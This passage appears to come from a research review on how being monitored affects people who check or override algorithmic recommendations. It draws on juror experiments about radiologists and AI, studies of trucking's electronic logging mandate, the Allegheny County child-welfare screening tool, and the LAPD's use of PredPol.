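Paid image labelling resembles oversight in some important ways. The worker forms a view, sees a recommendation and accepts or rejects it, and someone with power over her future work reviews the numbers. Almog's data also include each worker's answer from before the AI's choice appeared, which few workplace logs contain. But no claimant suffers from a wrong answer, and the worker has no hospital file to fetch, because the blurred image is all the evidence there is. Almog's specialist also saw how often workers changed their answers to match the AI, whereas the insurance supervisor sees how often reviewers reject its recommendation.

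### What observers and jurors blame people for

An overseer also has to think about what happens after a mistake. Elish based her crumple-zone argument on real accidents, which nobody can rerun with a different machine or operator. Experimenters can instead vary the details of a hypothetical accident and ask people who is at fault.

Three studies largely support the idea that giving people a supervisory role attracts blame to them. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), participants judged the supervisor of a supervised AI more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. They judged the other people and organisations connected with the system less responsible, and less deserving of punishment, when the AI was supervised. Participants in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*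 (2022) held the human driver responsible even for crashes that the driver could not reasonably have avoided. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people assigned more responsibility for a bad outcome to a human who worked with an AI than to one who worked with another human.

These experiments leave less room for the excuse that "the system recommended it". *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) tested the excuse directly by asking observers to judge people who had followed advice. Observers shifted slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one. The gap was two or three points on a measure where individual answers typically varied by about 25, so following AI advice excused people nearly as much as following human advice. Whether people blame the human or the machine more also depends on the comparison.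 *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one experiment in which people blamed the automated driver less than the human when both made errors, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

When an overseer decides whether to override an AI, the difference in blame between wrongly agreeing and wrongly overriding matters more than the total blame. A team led by Michael Bernstein measured something close to this difference in a study published in *NEJM AI*. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. The researchers varied what jurors heard about the AI. The table gives the results for a missed brain bleed. The exact figures in its last two rows come from AZmed,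 which sells radiology software.

| What jurors heard | Share who held the radiologist liable |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors knew how often its all-clears were wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI found it, and jurors knew that half of its alarms were false | 48.8% |

The radiologist made the same mistake, missing a bleed, in every condition. Jurors were much more likely to find against the radiologist if the AI had found the bleed, while an AI that had also missed it gave the radiologist only slight protection. Giving jurors information about the AI's errors helped the radiologist in both situations and removed the penalty for disagreeing with the AI.

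This gives radiologists a reason to defer especially to the AI's alarms. Suppose the software flags a bleed and the radiologist thinks it is a false alarm. Wrongly accepting the flag leads to an unnecessary follow-up, but wrongly rejecting it may badly harm the patient and leave a record of the software's warning. If she suspects a bleed that the software didn't flag, she has little reason to drop her suspicion, because jurors in the lawsuit experiment still held half of the radiologists liable when the AI had also missed the bleed. The evidence against her also depends on record-keeping, since jurors can penalize an override only if they learn what the AI recommended.

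The radiologist's workflow can also change the verdict. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up with the brain-bleed case, 282 participants heard about one of two procedures. The radiologist read the scan either once, after the AI had flagged it, or twice, before and after seeing the AI's result. In both versions she wrongly called it normal. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% found her at fault after the single read and 53% after the double read.

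AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may see a single read as passive deference to the machine, which is a strange way to describe a radiologist who rejected the machine's finding. Jurors may instead have given her credit for looking twice. The result also covers only cases in which the AI caught the problem, and AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a double read would help when the AI misses it too.

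In an earlier study by researchers at Georgetown University and ETH Zurich, 2,000 US adults judged a physician who had accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation of either standard or nonstandard care. The researchers concluded that doctors who follow AI advice to use a nonstandard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*.

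The participants in these experiments were members of the public who read short written scenarios. Their judgments give a rough estimate of the penalties an overseer might face, but nobody measured whether radiologists who know about such penalties override AI less often. Fear of lawsuits also differs from fear of a supervisor, who can see hundreds of decisions that never harmed anyone.

### Being tracked in general

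Some monitoring tracks keystrokes, screens or movements rather than accuracy or reliance on AI, and experiments suggest that it can affect whether people behave well. In an experiment reported in *Stripped of Agency*, Thiel and colleagues gave employees an opportunity to cheat, and those who believed that they were under electronic surveillance cheated more. The researchers think that monitored people feel less in control of their own conduct, so they find it easier to assign responsibility for it to whoever is watching. The effect was weaker when employees felt that their employer treated them fairly.

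In the cockpit, pilots who felt responsible made fewer errors. If surveillance instead shifts that feeling from the worker to the employer, an overseer may conclude that catching the software's mistakes is the employer's responsibility too. This inference is speculative, because Thiel and colleagues measured cheating and other misconduct, and their participants had no recommendations to check.

Whether a person or an algorithm does the monitoring also matters. Schlund and Zitek (2024) compared the two in four experiments in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance*. In two of them, people came up with ideas while supposedly being monitored by either a person or an algorithm. Those monitored by the algorithm criticised the monitoring more and performed worse. In another, people imagined working in a call centre, and were less inclined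 to resist algorithmic monitoring when it was meant to help them improve rather than to evaluate them.

Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, found a change that looks more like gaming the evaluation. They gave online workers a real task and told them whether a human or an AI would evaluate the result. Workers with an AI evaluator produced more, but their work was worse for a given quantity. They were also more likely to use outside tools, including AI models, although this did not explain the difference in quality. The workers may have thought an AI would reward volume or be less likely to notice careless work. Overseers might make the same guess if a program scores their written reasons.

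### Reconciling the results

Scrutiny reduced errors in the cockpit experiment and increased them in the Upwork experiment, but the two tested different kinds of scrutiny. Almog's specialist saw every worker's accuracy, including in the private group, so all of the workers were answering for accuracy. The public groups also had a second number to worry about. Adding that number increased errors, even though Almog had told workers that accuracy was what counted.

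The two tasks also gave people different ways to respond to scrutiny. Students in the simulated cockpit could check a gauge that was always right, so paying more attention directly reduced their errors. Almog's workers had only a blurred image and nothing else to check. The claims reviewer is more like the students, because she can open the hospital file as long as her employer gives her the 15 minutes. If the employer audits her accuracy but leaves her no time to check, she may be closer to Almog's workers.

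The effect of visibility probably depends on what people think the observer wants. Upwork workers assumed that they had to show independence from the AI to make a good impression. The insurance reviewers have heard their supervisor question the person with the most overrides, which gives them a reason to agree with the AI. In Almog's model, an expected reward for relying on the AI raises the cutoff above 85%, so the worker switches to the AI's answer even when she has good reason to trust her own. Accuracy falls in that case too, because any expected reward or penalty for reliance moves her cutoff away from the most accurate one. Almog tested only a situation in which workers expected a penalty, so the model's prediction about rewards is untested.

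The same applies to employers who count how much their staff use AI. Almog's workers thought a similar count would reflect badly on them, but their employer had not asked anyone to use the AI more. A company that praises heavy users might well get the opposite response.

All of these experiments are short. Almog's effect was steady across the 50 images, but those took only half an hour. Wilkins pointed out that nobody knew how long the effects of accountability last. Over a year, a reviewer might stop noticing the dashboard, or she might learn which overrides lead to questions and avoid only those.

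The machines in these experiments were also wrong unusually often. Half of the suggestions in the proposal-writing exercise were flawed, and even the cockpit aid failed on 12 events in 100. If real software makes one serious error in 1,000 cases, overseers get far less practice at catching errors and have less reason to look for them. The accountability that kept students alert for an hour might not be enough to keep these overseers alert.

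Low stakes could bias these results in either direction. Nobody is hurt when a freelancer labels a boat as a car, so the workers had little moral reason to resist concern for their image, and an experiment like this may overstate how easily that concern changes a decision. It may also understate the effect, because the most that Almog's workers could lose was a second job worth $20. An employee who could lose her salary has a stronger reason to please the person watching, and might approve a recommendation she would have rejected in a laboratory.

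## Field studies of truck drivers and other tracked workers

The US trucking industry has monitored very large numbers of people in the same way for years, with their pay at stake, which no laboratory can do. Since December 2017, the federal government has required most long-haul drivers to use a device that records when they drive. Most of the drivers do not oversee AI, but researchers could compare changes in working hours, which the device measures, with changes in speeding, which the government does not require it to measure.

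### What the device records

Federal rules have limited truckers' hours since the 1930s. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's (FMCSA's) *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations* gives the current limits. After 10 consecutive hours off duty, a driver carrying goods may drive for up to 11 hours, all within 14 hours of starting work. Lunch and waiting at a warehouse count towards the 14 hours, so a long delay can leave him less time to drive. He must also take a half-hour break after eight hours of driving and stay within a weekly limit. In adverse driving conditions he can extend both daily limits by up to two hours.

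Drivers used to record their hours in paper logs, which were easy to falsify. FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015) made electronic logging devices compulsory. These connect to the truck's engine and record driving time automatically. They must also save the time, mileage and location when the engine starts or stops, when the driver changes status (from driving to resting, for example), and at least hourly while the truck is moving. The location only has to be accurate to about a mile, and the rule does not require companies to follow trucks in real time.

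Most drivers had to have a device by December 18, 2017. Companies with an older type of recorder could keep using it until December 2019, and trucks from before model year 2000 are exempt. Drivers can correct an entry if they give a reason, but the device is supposed to prevent anyone from shortening the driving time. If the company wants a change, the driver has to confirm it. The device cannot detect whether the driver of a parked truck is loading it or sleeping, so drivers enter that themselves. The company keeps receipts and dispatch records that an inspector can compare with those entries.

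FMCSA forecast that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and save 26 lives a year. But about four-fifths of the dollar value of the benefits it expected came from reduced paperwork.

### How companies used it

Karen Levy, a sociologist at Cornell University, began studying truckers in 2011, when the mandate was still a proposal. For her book *Data Driven* (2022), she did fieldwork at industry trade shows, law offices and truck-stop bars. She interviewed drivers, met regulators and managers, and sat in on meetings, according to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal.

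The government required a fairly limited record, but companies usually got much more. In an Odd Lots podcast interview (*Transcript*), Levy compares the mandate to an order to buy a phone that makes calls, when nearly every phone on sale also takes photos and connects to the internet. Logging devices likewise tend to come as part of a fleet-management system, which may also report fuel use, speed, hard braking and lane changes, and carry messages between the driver and the office. Once a company has paid for the hardware, the extra monitoring is cheap. In Phenomenal World's *Cyborg Trucking* (2022), Levy calls the mandate a "scaffold" for company surveillance.

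Companies used the extra data to rank drivers. Some companies posted lists in the office of their most fuel-efficient drivers, and one paid small bonuses to drivers' wives when their husbands met a fuel target.

The hours record also changed arguments about whether a driver was fit to drive. Jotwell's review retells an exchange from the book in which managers messaged a sleeping driver repeatedly over 90 minutes, sometimes a minute apart. They asked why he wasn't moving when he still had legal driving time left, telling him "You have hours". He replied that there was a bad storm. Three minutes later they answered that the Weather Channel showed a small rain shower in his area.

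The 11-hour limit is a maximum, and a driver can be exhausted after six hours. The managers treated the time remaining as evidence that he could drive, and when he described the weather outside his window, they contradicted him with a forecast. Levy told Odd Lots that companies use such abstract data to challenge workers' accounts because it is measurable. Drivers often told her that monitors in the cab made them feel like criminals or children. In Truckers News' *New book considers the impact of electronic logging devices on drivers*, she attributes this feeling to the implied message that nobody trusts a driver to know the right thing to do.

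### Who could overrule the record

The sleeping driver could legally refuse to drive, because federal rules forbid anyone to drive a truck while ill or fatigued, regardless of the hours shown in the log. But his employer could question the decision immediately, and he had no device to prove that he was tired.

The law offers some protection against this kind of pressure. A federal appeals court struck down an earlier logging rule in 2011 because FMCSA had not dealt with the risk that companies would use the devices to harass drivers. The 2015 rule therefore bans harassment and requires any device that makes sounds to have a mute or volume control for when the driver is in his bunk. But FMCSA can penalise harassment only if it also finds that the driver broke the hours rules or drove while ill or fatigued, so a driver may have a case if he gives in and drives tired, but probably not if he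 refuses and puts up with the messages.

The dispatcher could also have accepted the driver's word over the number on her screen. That would have overridden the record in the everyday sense, but the delivery would have been late and her own manager might have asked about it. Levy's example shows a company using the record to press a driver, but one exchange is not enough to establish how often dispatchers did this or how often they let drivers sleep.

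Roadside inspectors come closest to being overseers, since their job includes deciding whether to believe the log. American Affairs' *Panopticons of the Interstate*, a review of Levy's book by a working trucker, describes how electronic logging devices changed that job. Inspectors could take a paper logbook away and check it against the driver's other documents while the driver waited. To inspect an electronic log, they had to climb into the cab, and menus differed between the many brands of device. Some inspectors who didn't know the system gave it only a cursory look. Drivers noticed this, and many put a sticker on the truck saying it had a device, sometimes when it didn't, which discouraged some inspectors from asking about it.

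In terms of the earlier model, the device made checking harder. It may also have made checks seem less necessary, because people thought electronic logs were hard to falsify. These observations date from early in the mandate, and officers may have become more thorough as they learned the systems.

### Drivers and companies that worked around it

Drivers resisted by tampering with the equipment, logging their driving under another name or in a category that didn't count, or leaving the industry. The trucker who reviewed the book says drivers break the hours rules for money, to get home for the weekend, or because they object to surveillance on principle.

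Levy was surprised at how often companies helped drivers get around the device. The companies wanted control over drivers and a clean federal record, but they also wanted the freight to arrive. While she was sitting with a dispatcher, a driver called to say that he was about four miles from his destination and out of hours. The dispatcher told him how to cover the distance without the device registering it as driving. The driver was gaming the device on a manager's instructions, and the log would have shown that he stopped on time.

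Some device makers allegedly helped companies falsify driving logs. On November 12, 2026, FMCSA announced the removal of 133 devices from its approved list, the most it has ever removed at once. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) reports the agency's allegations, including that some providers ran support lines that companies could call to have driving time erased and rest periods invented. Some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 mph, which can happen when someone shortens the driving time in a log but leaves the distance unchanged. Makers certify their own devices, and the American Trucking Associations, an industry group, wants independent certification instead.

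### What happened to violations and crashes

Interviews can explain why drivers might rush or cheat, but measuring the mandate's effect requires a comparison group. In *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) used a method called difference-in-differences to compare small trucking companies with the largest ones, many of which had installed logging devices years before the deadline. The deadline changed little for the largest companies and a great deal for small ones. A bad winter or a busy year for freight should affect both groups, so the mandate is a plausible cause of any change that appears only among the small companies.

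The University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* describes a study of four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 1, 2018. Eight large carriers served as the comparison group.

Drivers did keep to the hours rules better. Before the mandate, inspectors caught independent owner-operators in an intentional violation, such as a false log or driving past the daily limit, in 10.6% of inspections. The share fell to 8.0% in the first months, and to 6.0% after April 1, 2018, when penalties became stricter. These figures come from MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, where the researchers described an earlier version of the analysis.

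Unsafe driving moved the other way. The table compares weekly averages from roughly the first eight months of 2017 and of 2018.

| | Independent owner-operators | Carriers with two to six trucks | Large carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in unsafe-driving violations | +43.4% | +18.6% | +6.5% |
| Change in crashes | +11.6% | Roughly the same pattern as owner-operators | Slight fall, not statistically significant |

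The first row includes speeding, following too closely and frequent lane changes. Among owner-operators, these violations rose from 248 a week to 356. These are raw changes, not adjusted for other differences between the groups. The university's summary of the published paper gives a smaller rise of 26% for carriers with a single truck, and a 43% fall in hours violations.

More small carriers on the road, or more miles per carrier, could have produced the same pattern. The researchers accounted for this using a freight shipment index and federal registration data, and also accounted for the number of inspections. Their conclusion about crashes stayed the same.

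The cautious conclusion is that crashes among small carriers did not fall relative to those among large ones, and "may have increased". In the University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*, Balthrop goes further, saying that the extra unsafe driving probably caused more accidents. Raw figures for other company sizes are consistent with the least-affected carriers changing least. Overdrive's *Study* reports that carriers with 21 to 100 trucks averaged 373 crashes a week before the mandate and 369 afterwards. But raw counts are weak evidence of cause, and the data end less than nine months after the mandate began.

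The fall in hours violations is also less certain than it looks, because inspectors partly rely on the log to detect them. Some of the fall could reflect better concealment of the kind FMCSA alleged in 2026. But paper logs also hid many violations, so the true number before the mandate was probably higher than recorded. Inspection data alone cannot show whether the true fall was larger or smaller than the recorded one.

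### Did the risk move from hours to speed?

Scott and colleagues borrow the term "offense displacement" from criminology. If the police guard one street, burglars may move to the next. Most interstate drivers earn more when they cover more miles, and the mandate did not change that. A driver who used to cover 660 miles in 12 hours at an average of 55 mph now has to average 60 mph to cover them in 11.

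Levy thinks the rigidity of the limit also matters. A driver allowed roughly 11 hours can stop to check a tyre that seems wrong and arrive five minutes late. If the device will record those five minutes as a violation, he has a reason to skip the stop or drive faster.

The strongest objection comes from Steve Bryan, then head of the data firm Vigillo. In *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, published in the trucking trade magazine CCJ, he says that speeding violations fell dramatically across the industry from the eight months before April 1, 2018 to the eight months after. He thinks drivers slowed down because companies that bought logging devices often got telematics with them and could now see how fast their trucks were going. He did not dispute the findings on crashes.

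The two results can both be true. Bryan looked at the whole industry, where large fleets count heavily, while the rise that Scott and colleagues found was concentrated in very small firms. Bryan's periods also cover different seasons, and his "before" period includes more than three months when the mandate was already in force. Scott and colleagues compared similar months in two years and had a comparison group, so their design better isolates the mandate's effect.

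Bryan's explanation is still useful. An owner-operator with one truck has no manager to ask him about his speed, even if his device records it. In a large fleet somebody might ask, so speed is monitored too. If this is right, drivers sped up where only their hours had consequences and slowed down where their speed did as well. CCJ's *Crash rates unchanged by ELDs despite increased HOS compliance, study concludes* mentions earlier research that linked logging devices with fewer accidents at larger firms. But those firms chose to install the devices and may have been safer for other reasons. A cleaner test would compare small carriers that bought a basic logger with similar ones that also had someone watching their drivers' speed.

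Time pressure is only one possible reason for the rise. Levy reports that veteran drivers, who had often gone millions of miles without an accident, objected most to the device, and that some quit. If less experienced people replaced them, unsafe driving could rise even if no individual driver sped up. The published comparison groups drivers by company size, so it doesn't show how much of the rise came from each cause.

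There is fairly good evidence that tighter logging increased unsafe driving in small firms, and weaker evidence that it increased crashes. About five years after enforcement began, the government could not confirm that the mandate had made roads safer, according to FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*.

Two trials planned for 2027 may provide a better test of the time-pressure explanation. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Hours of Service Pilot Programs* (2026), they would let drivers pause the 14-hour clock or divide their rest periods differently. FMCSA wants to know whether drivers are safer when they have more control over their schedules. If drivers speed less when they can pause the clock but still use the same logging device, the rigid limit is probably one cause of speeding.

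### Cameras, routes and the Tempe crash

Cameras can extend monitoring from the truck to the driver's body. Levy describes systems that look for fluttering eyelids or a nodding head and report a drowsy driver to the office. Such a report could help the sleeping driver show that he was too tired to drive even though he had hours left, but the camera could also weaken his case if it found him alert when he felt exhausted.

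Amazon began putting AI cameras in its delivery contractors' vans in 2021. Drivers complained to reporters that the cameras recorded violations when another car cut in front of them or when they glanced at a mirror. A person who reviews such an alert before it affects the driver's score is overseeing the AI. The complaints do not show how often reviewers cleared drivers, which would depend partly on what the reviewers' own employer measured about their work.

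Delivery drivers also receive recommendations. UPS's route software gives drivers an order for their stops, and the company can measure how closely they follow it. Like the override rate on the insurance supervisor's dashboard, this measures agreement with an algorithm. If a driver leaves a shop until last because he knows it doesn't open until ten, his compliance score falls whether his order was faster or slower than the software's. To find out which it was, the company would need to compare the miles and late deliveries on both routes, but it can only observe the one he drove.

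The fatal crash of Uber's self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, which earlier sections treated as a question of blame, suggests a need for more supervision. The safety driver was an overseer whose only task was to watch the road and take over if the software failed. US investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also faulted Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly and for doing too little about the complacency that sets in when a machine usually works. The car had a camera facing the driver, but managers rarely reviewed the footage.

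Monitoring the driver's eyes would have measured something close to her job, since she could do nearly all of her checking by looking through the windscreen. She would probably have put the phone away if she had expected someone to review the footage that week, though this can't be tested, and a driver can face the road without paying attention to it. The same camera would be much less useful in the insurance office, where a reviewer can look at her screen all day without opening a hospital file.

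### Tracked workers outside transport

Truckers feel unusually strongly about independence, so their reactions may not be typical. Sum, Shi and Fox (2025), in *It's Always a Losing Game*, studied workers in a range of other jobs. They found 783 posts about workplace surveillance from 2019 to 2022 on nine work-related Reddit forums, and analysed a random 200 with their comments. They also interviewed ten employees and managers from fields including operations, customer service, marketing and food service.

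Workers said tracking caused them stress, made them less productive and put them at greater risk of discipline. They also thought it made managers more suspicious. Some complained to each other, hid what they were doing, deliberately worked slowly or quit. The researchers point out that these tactics were mostly individual, which reflects how little power the workers had to change the monitoring.

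The post that gave the study its title describes employers who compare each worker's speed with the average and discipline those who fall below it. Workers sacrifice quality and safety to go faster, but when everyone does this, the average rises and they have to speed up again.

The posts are good evidence that these reactions exist but not of how common they are, because people who accept monitoring have little reason to write about it. The researchers also kept only posts with at least the typical number of comments for their forum, and 78 of the 200 came from two forums that lean politically against employers.

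Sum and colleagues review earlier studies in which call-centre workers left lines open after customers hung up, or pretended to be on the phone, which kept a measure of activity high without helping anybody. The studies also describe London bus drivers who changed how they drove to avoid being flagged by a monitoring system or to beat their previous scores.

### What carries over to people who check AI

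The truck driver studies show that a measure with real penalties can change how people do their ordinary jobs, and that the change may spread to things nobody is measuring. This supports the concern, from multitask theory, about speed targets for overseers. But the drivers' income depended on covering the miles, so they had a strong reason to look for another way to do it. The claims reviewer's pay doesn't depend on whether the claimant gets his money. If the dashboard discourages her from overriding the AI, she may look for a workaround, as the drivers did, or she may approve the refusal. The trucking data don't show which is more likely.

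Levy's point about veterans could matter a lot in an office. The most experienced reviewers might dislike the dashboard most and leave, and their replacements might be less confident and override the AI less often. The team would then defer more, even if the dashboard didn't change how any individual reviewer made decisions. An employer who compared only the reviewers who stayed would miss this effect.

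In trucking, dispatchers and allegedly even device makers helped drivers game their logs to look clean, because the freight still had to move. An insurance supervisor whose bonus depends on his team's override rate might likewise show reviewers how to re-code a claim.

None of these studies of monitored drivers and office workers can be used to calculate how often overseers rubber-stamp AI decisions. The closest parallel to a watched overseer in this literature may be the schoolteacher. Sum and colleagues describe a study by Lu and colleagues of teachers who used surveillance technology on their students while supervisors and parents monitored the teachers. When the teachers' use of the technology became a measure of their own performance, they chose which data to highlight and which to leave out.

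## Field studies of officials and professionals who can override an algorithm

The people who answer the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, see an algorithm's risk score before they decide whether the county should investigate a family. Their agency counts how often they reject the highest scores.

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, studied nine call screeners and four supervisors at the hotline. They visited twice over two weeks and spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing. They asked people to think aloud as they worked, and interviewed all 13 for an average of about 47 minutes each. They observed only 21 decisions that involved the score, too few to calculate an override rate, so most of the evidence about pressure comes from what workers said.

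### How the Allegheny score works

When a teacher or relative reports a concern about a child, a call screener records the details and looks up the family in public records. The screener then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county has used since 2016. It combines hundreds of pieces of information from administrative records into one score between 1 and 20. A high score means that the child is more likely to be placed outside the home within two years, according to a companion study by the same team, *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022). The score does not estimate whether the caller's allegation is true.

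The screener recommends screening the report in, so that a caseworker follows it up, or screening it out. A supervisor reads the recommendation, the score and the case report, and makes the final decision. If the score is below 18, both can freely disagree with it. A score of 18 or more triggers what the staff call a high-risk protocol, or a mandatory screen-in. The supervisor can still screen the report out, but only by going through an override process and writing down the reasons.

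An unnecessary screen-in puts a family through an investigation, and a wrong screen-out may leave a child in danger. If a supervisor screens out a report that scored 19 and the child is later hurt, the file will show that she rejected a warning. So she has a reason to defer to high scores even if nobody counts her overrides.

### Monthly meetings and an unstated limit

The county's internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode mandatory screen-ins. Some workers had attended these meetings, and others had only heard about them. They did not know whether the team had an acceptable rate in mind, but they felt that in some months they had exceeded an unspoken limit. One supervisor believed that "someone's watching" to make sure that most of the high-risk reports went forward.

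Some screeners and supervisors said they therefore sometimes agreed with the score against their own judgement. One worker described a common situation in which the allegation is minor and nobody sees a safety concern, but the family's history pushes the score into the high-risk range. The screener asks whether the report has to go forward, and the worker helps the screener through it because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

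This is rubber-stamping without automation bias, since these workers, like the claims reviewer, had already noticed the problem.

The meetings measured agreement with the algorithm, and Kawakami and colleagues found that workers got little feedback on the quality of their decisions. A supervisor with many overrides would therefore have had no accuracy figure to defend herself with. Leaving the limit on overrides unstated may have added to the pressure to agree. If staff had known that the team would accept, say, one override in four, they could have saved their overrides for the cases they felt surest about. Without a stated limit, any override might have attracted attention.

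Screeners may also have felt this pressure in cases outside the protocol. One call screener told the researchers that the score had never changed a recommendation. The researchers then watched the same screener see a high score and switch from screening a report out to screening it in, saying "I have to recommend it". The score was below 18, so no rule required the switch. The screener may have felt watched, misremembered the threshold or simply found the score persuasive.

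Caseworkers pushed in the opposite direction. They have to investigate every report that gets through, and they complained to supervisors about weak ones. Since caseworkers don't see the score, a supervisor who had let a report through because of it could not easily explain why. During the researchers' visit, one supervisor screened out a report with a score of 13 partly to spare the caseworkers. A screener guessed that the county would need at least 50% more caseworkers if the hotline always followed the tool. In the earlier model, complaints like these make following the recommendation less appealing, and may partly offset the deterrent to overriding it.

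### Writing reasons that lead nowhere

The tool's designers meant the override form to make workers slow down and reflect. It also gave workers a place to report scores that looked wrong. But the workers found the form tedious and of little value, and Kawakami and colleagues think some may have accepted high scores partly to avoid the extra work.

The county required this writing only for overrides, whereas the students in Tao and colleagues' experiment had to give a reason for either choice. The county did not try a form that covered both, so nobody knows whether it would have worked better there.

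Workers might have minded the writing less if it had achieved something. One supervisor usually got no sign that anyone had read the explanations. When administrators did reply, workers often found the replies dismissive or even hostile because they defended the score. "We are told why we're wrong", one worker said. Some stopped giving feedback. Workers also believed they disagreed with the tool less than they once had, and said they talked about its flaws with colleagues less often.

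The administrators' side is missing, and some of their defences of the score may have been correct. The county had also responded to staff at least once, in 2018, when it added the type of allegation to the model because workers wanted the score to take allegations into account. Some of the decline in disagreement could therefore reflect a better tool, and some could be habit. But if people have stopped reporting errors because they expect an argument, a falling override rate is a bad sign. The analytics team could not have distinguished between these explanations using the count alone.

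Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, spent two years studying another child-welfare agency. Caseworkers there also had to repair the disruption that faulty algorithms caused to procedures and decisions, with limited time and under pressure from the organisation. An overseer doing these repairs has less time to question the next recommendation.

### Overrides that went ahead anyway

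The same 13 people also gave Kawakami and colleagues plenty of evidence that staff were not working in fear. Screeners and supervisors said they decided whether to override mainly by looking at the allegation and the family's circumstances. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the tool had included the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. The workers knew this and overrode the score. They also learned to recognise "retaliation reports", in which parents in a custody dispute keep reporting each other. Each report can push the score up even when the child is in no more danger.

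They also corrected low scores. In another case, they screened in a low-scoring report because of what the caller said about a relative who was visiting the child. The tool's data did not include the relative's visit.

These overseers often knew relevant facts that were missing from the model's data, unlike Almog's freelancers, who worked from blurred images. This makes the overseers' overrides more likely to be right, and statistical studies of the county's decisions have found that workers often caught erroneous scores.

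Most workers said the score played a fairly minor part in their decisions, and one hated it and thought it should have no role. But all four supervisors and four of the nine screeners used it when they were unsure about a case. One screener thought it had made the office's decisions more consistent. Another relied on it more when a caller described something like a dirty house, because the screener's own reaction might be a moral judgement rather than an assessment of risk.

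Deference in these cases was a considered choice, but the county's record would look the same if it had come from fear of the monthly meeting.

It is also hard to call any of these decisions right or wrong. Workers mostly asked whether a child was safe now, whereas the tool predicted removal over two years, so a worker's judgement could differ from the prediction without either being factually wrong. Some workers thought the longer view was useful, but others thought it had nothing to do with their job. One pointed out that the agency's involvement itself makes removal more likely, because only the agency can remove a child. When workers approved a report against their own judgement, the investigation may sometimes have found a real danger.

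### Keeping the model secret to prevent gaming

Allegheny County published a good deal about the tool online, but it deliberately told hotline screeners very little about how the model worked. The people who designed and ran it worried that screeners who knew which inputs mattered would adjust them to get the score they wanted. The claims reviewer does this when she re-codes a claim. The worry was reasonable, because screeners choose the category of allegation and enter the people connected with the case.

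The staff tried to work out for themselves what affected the score. Screeners looked through a family's history and bet informally on what the score would be. Workers also ran the tool with and without a particular family member and compared the results. They described this as a way to learn how the score changed, though in a log it might look like an attempt to get a better number. One person admitted to holding back when entering allegation types that might raise a score unfairly. That comes closer to gaming the tool, although choosing a category always takes some judgement.

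They guessed many of the factors correctly, but not all. Several believed that the score rose with the number of people in a report. Additional parents and alleged perpetrators did raise it, but additional children lowered it. One supervisor thought that receiving public assistance raised a family's score, although the county had removed welfare records from the model in November 2018. Another re-ran a score and saw it change from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the information.

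An overseer who is wrong about how a tool scores families can override the wrong cases. If she thinks a score is high only because the family receives benefits, she may dismiss it when the real reason is one she would have taken seriously. Workers also came to see the tool as unreliable. Kawakami and colleagues doubt that secrecy achieved its purpose, since workers were learning how to shift the score anyway. In the companion study, staff responded well to proposed designs that would help them understand the score or give feedback on it.

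Radiologists face a similar problem when software gives a result without reasons. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) examines three departments of a large US hospital. The radiologists became less certain when the AI's results differed from their first opinions, which happened often. Only the radiologists in one department consistently worked the AI's results into their final judgements, by taking the time to compare its findings with their own. The study attributes this pattern to the software's opacity rather than to who was watching, so it provides little evidence about surveillance. It does show that people with the authority to override an AI may still lack a good basis for deciding when to do so.

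### Police officers who objected to being tracked

At the hotline, counting overrides seems to have made some people defer. Research on the police suggests that tracking can also make them resist.

The sociologist Sarah Brayne interviewed and observed 75 people over two and a half years for a study of the Los Angeles Police Department. In 2012 the department began using PredPol, software that uses the type, place and time of past crimes to predict where crime is likely. At the start of a shift, officers received maps marked with boxes about 500 feet on a side. Their superiors encouraged them to spend time in the boxes between calls. The officers decided what to do there and how long to stay, and typed the number of minutes into their car's computer.

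Most patrol officers told Brayne some version of "I already know where the crime's at". A captain said he usually answered an officer with ten years on the same beat by asking why there was still crime there. Brayne thinks the officers objected partly because they feared the software devalued their experience.

Officers also believed that predictive policing put them under surveillance. On a ride-along, Brayne was surprised to see an officer type in the car's location by hand. Every car had a device that could report its position every five seconds, but the department had left the devices off because the officers' union objected. The record of who followed the software's recommendations therefore depended on officers' own reports. Brayne does not say that officers made up the time they reported, but without the locators a commander would have had trouble checking it.

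Not everyone resisted, and one sergeant drove to a PredPol box because its location seemed odd and he wanted to see what was happening there. The department stopped using PredPol in spring 2020, after years of local opposition and national criticism about racial bias and civil liberties, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*.

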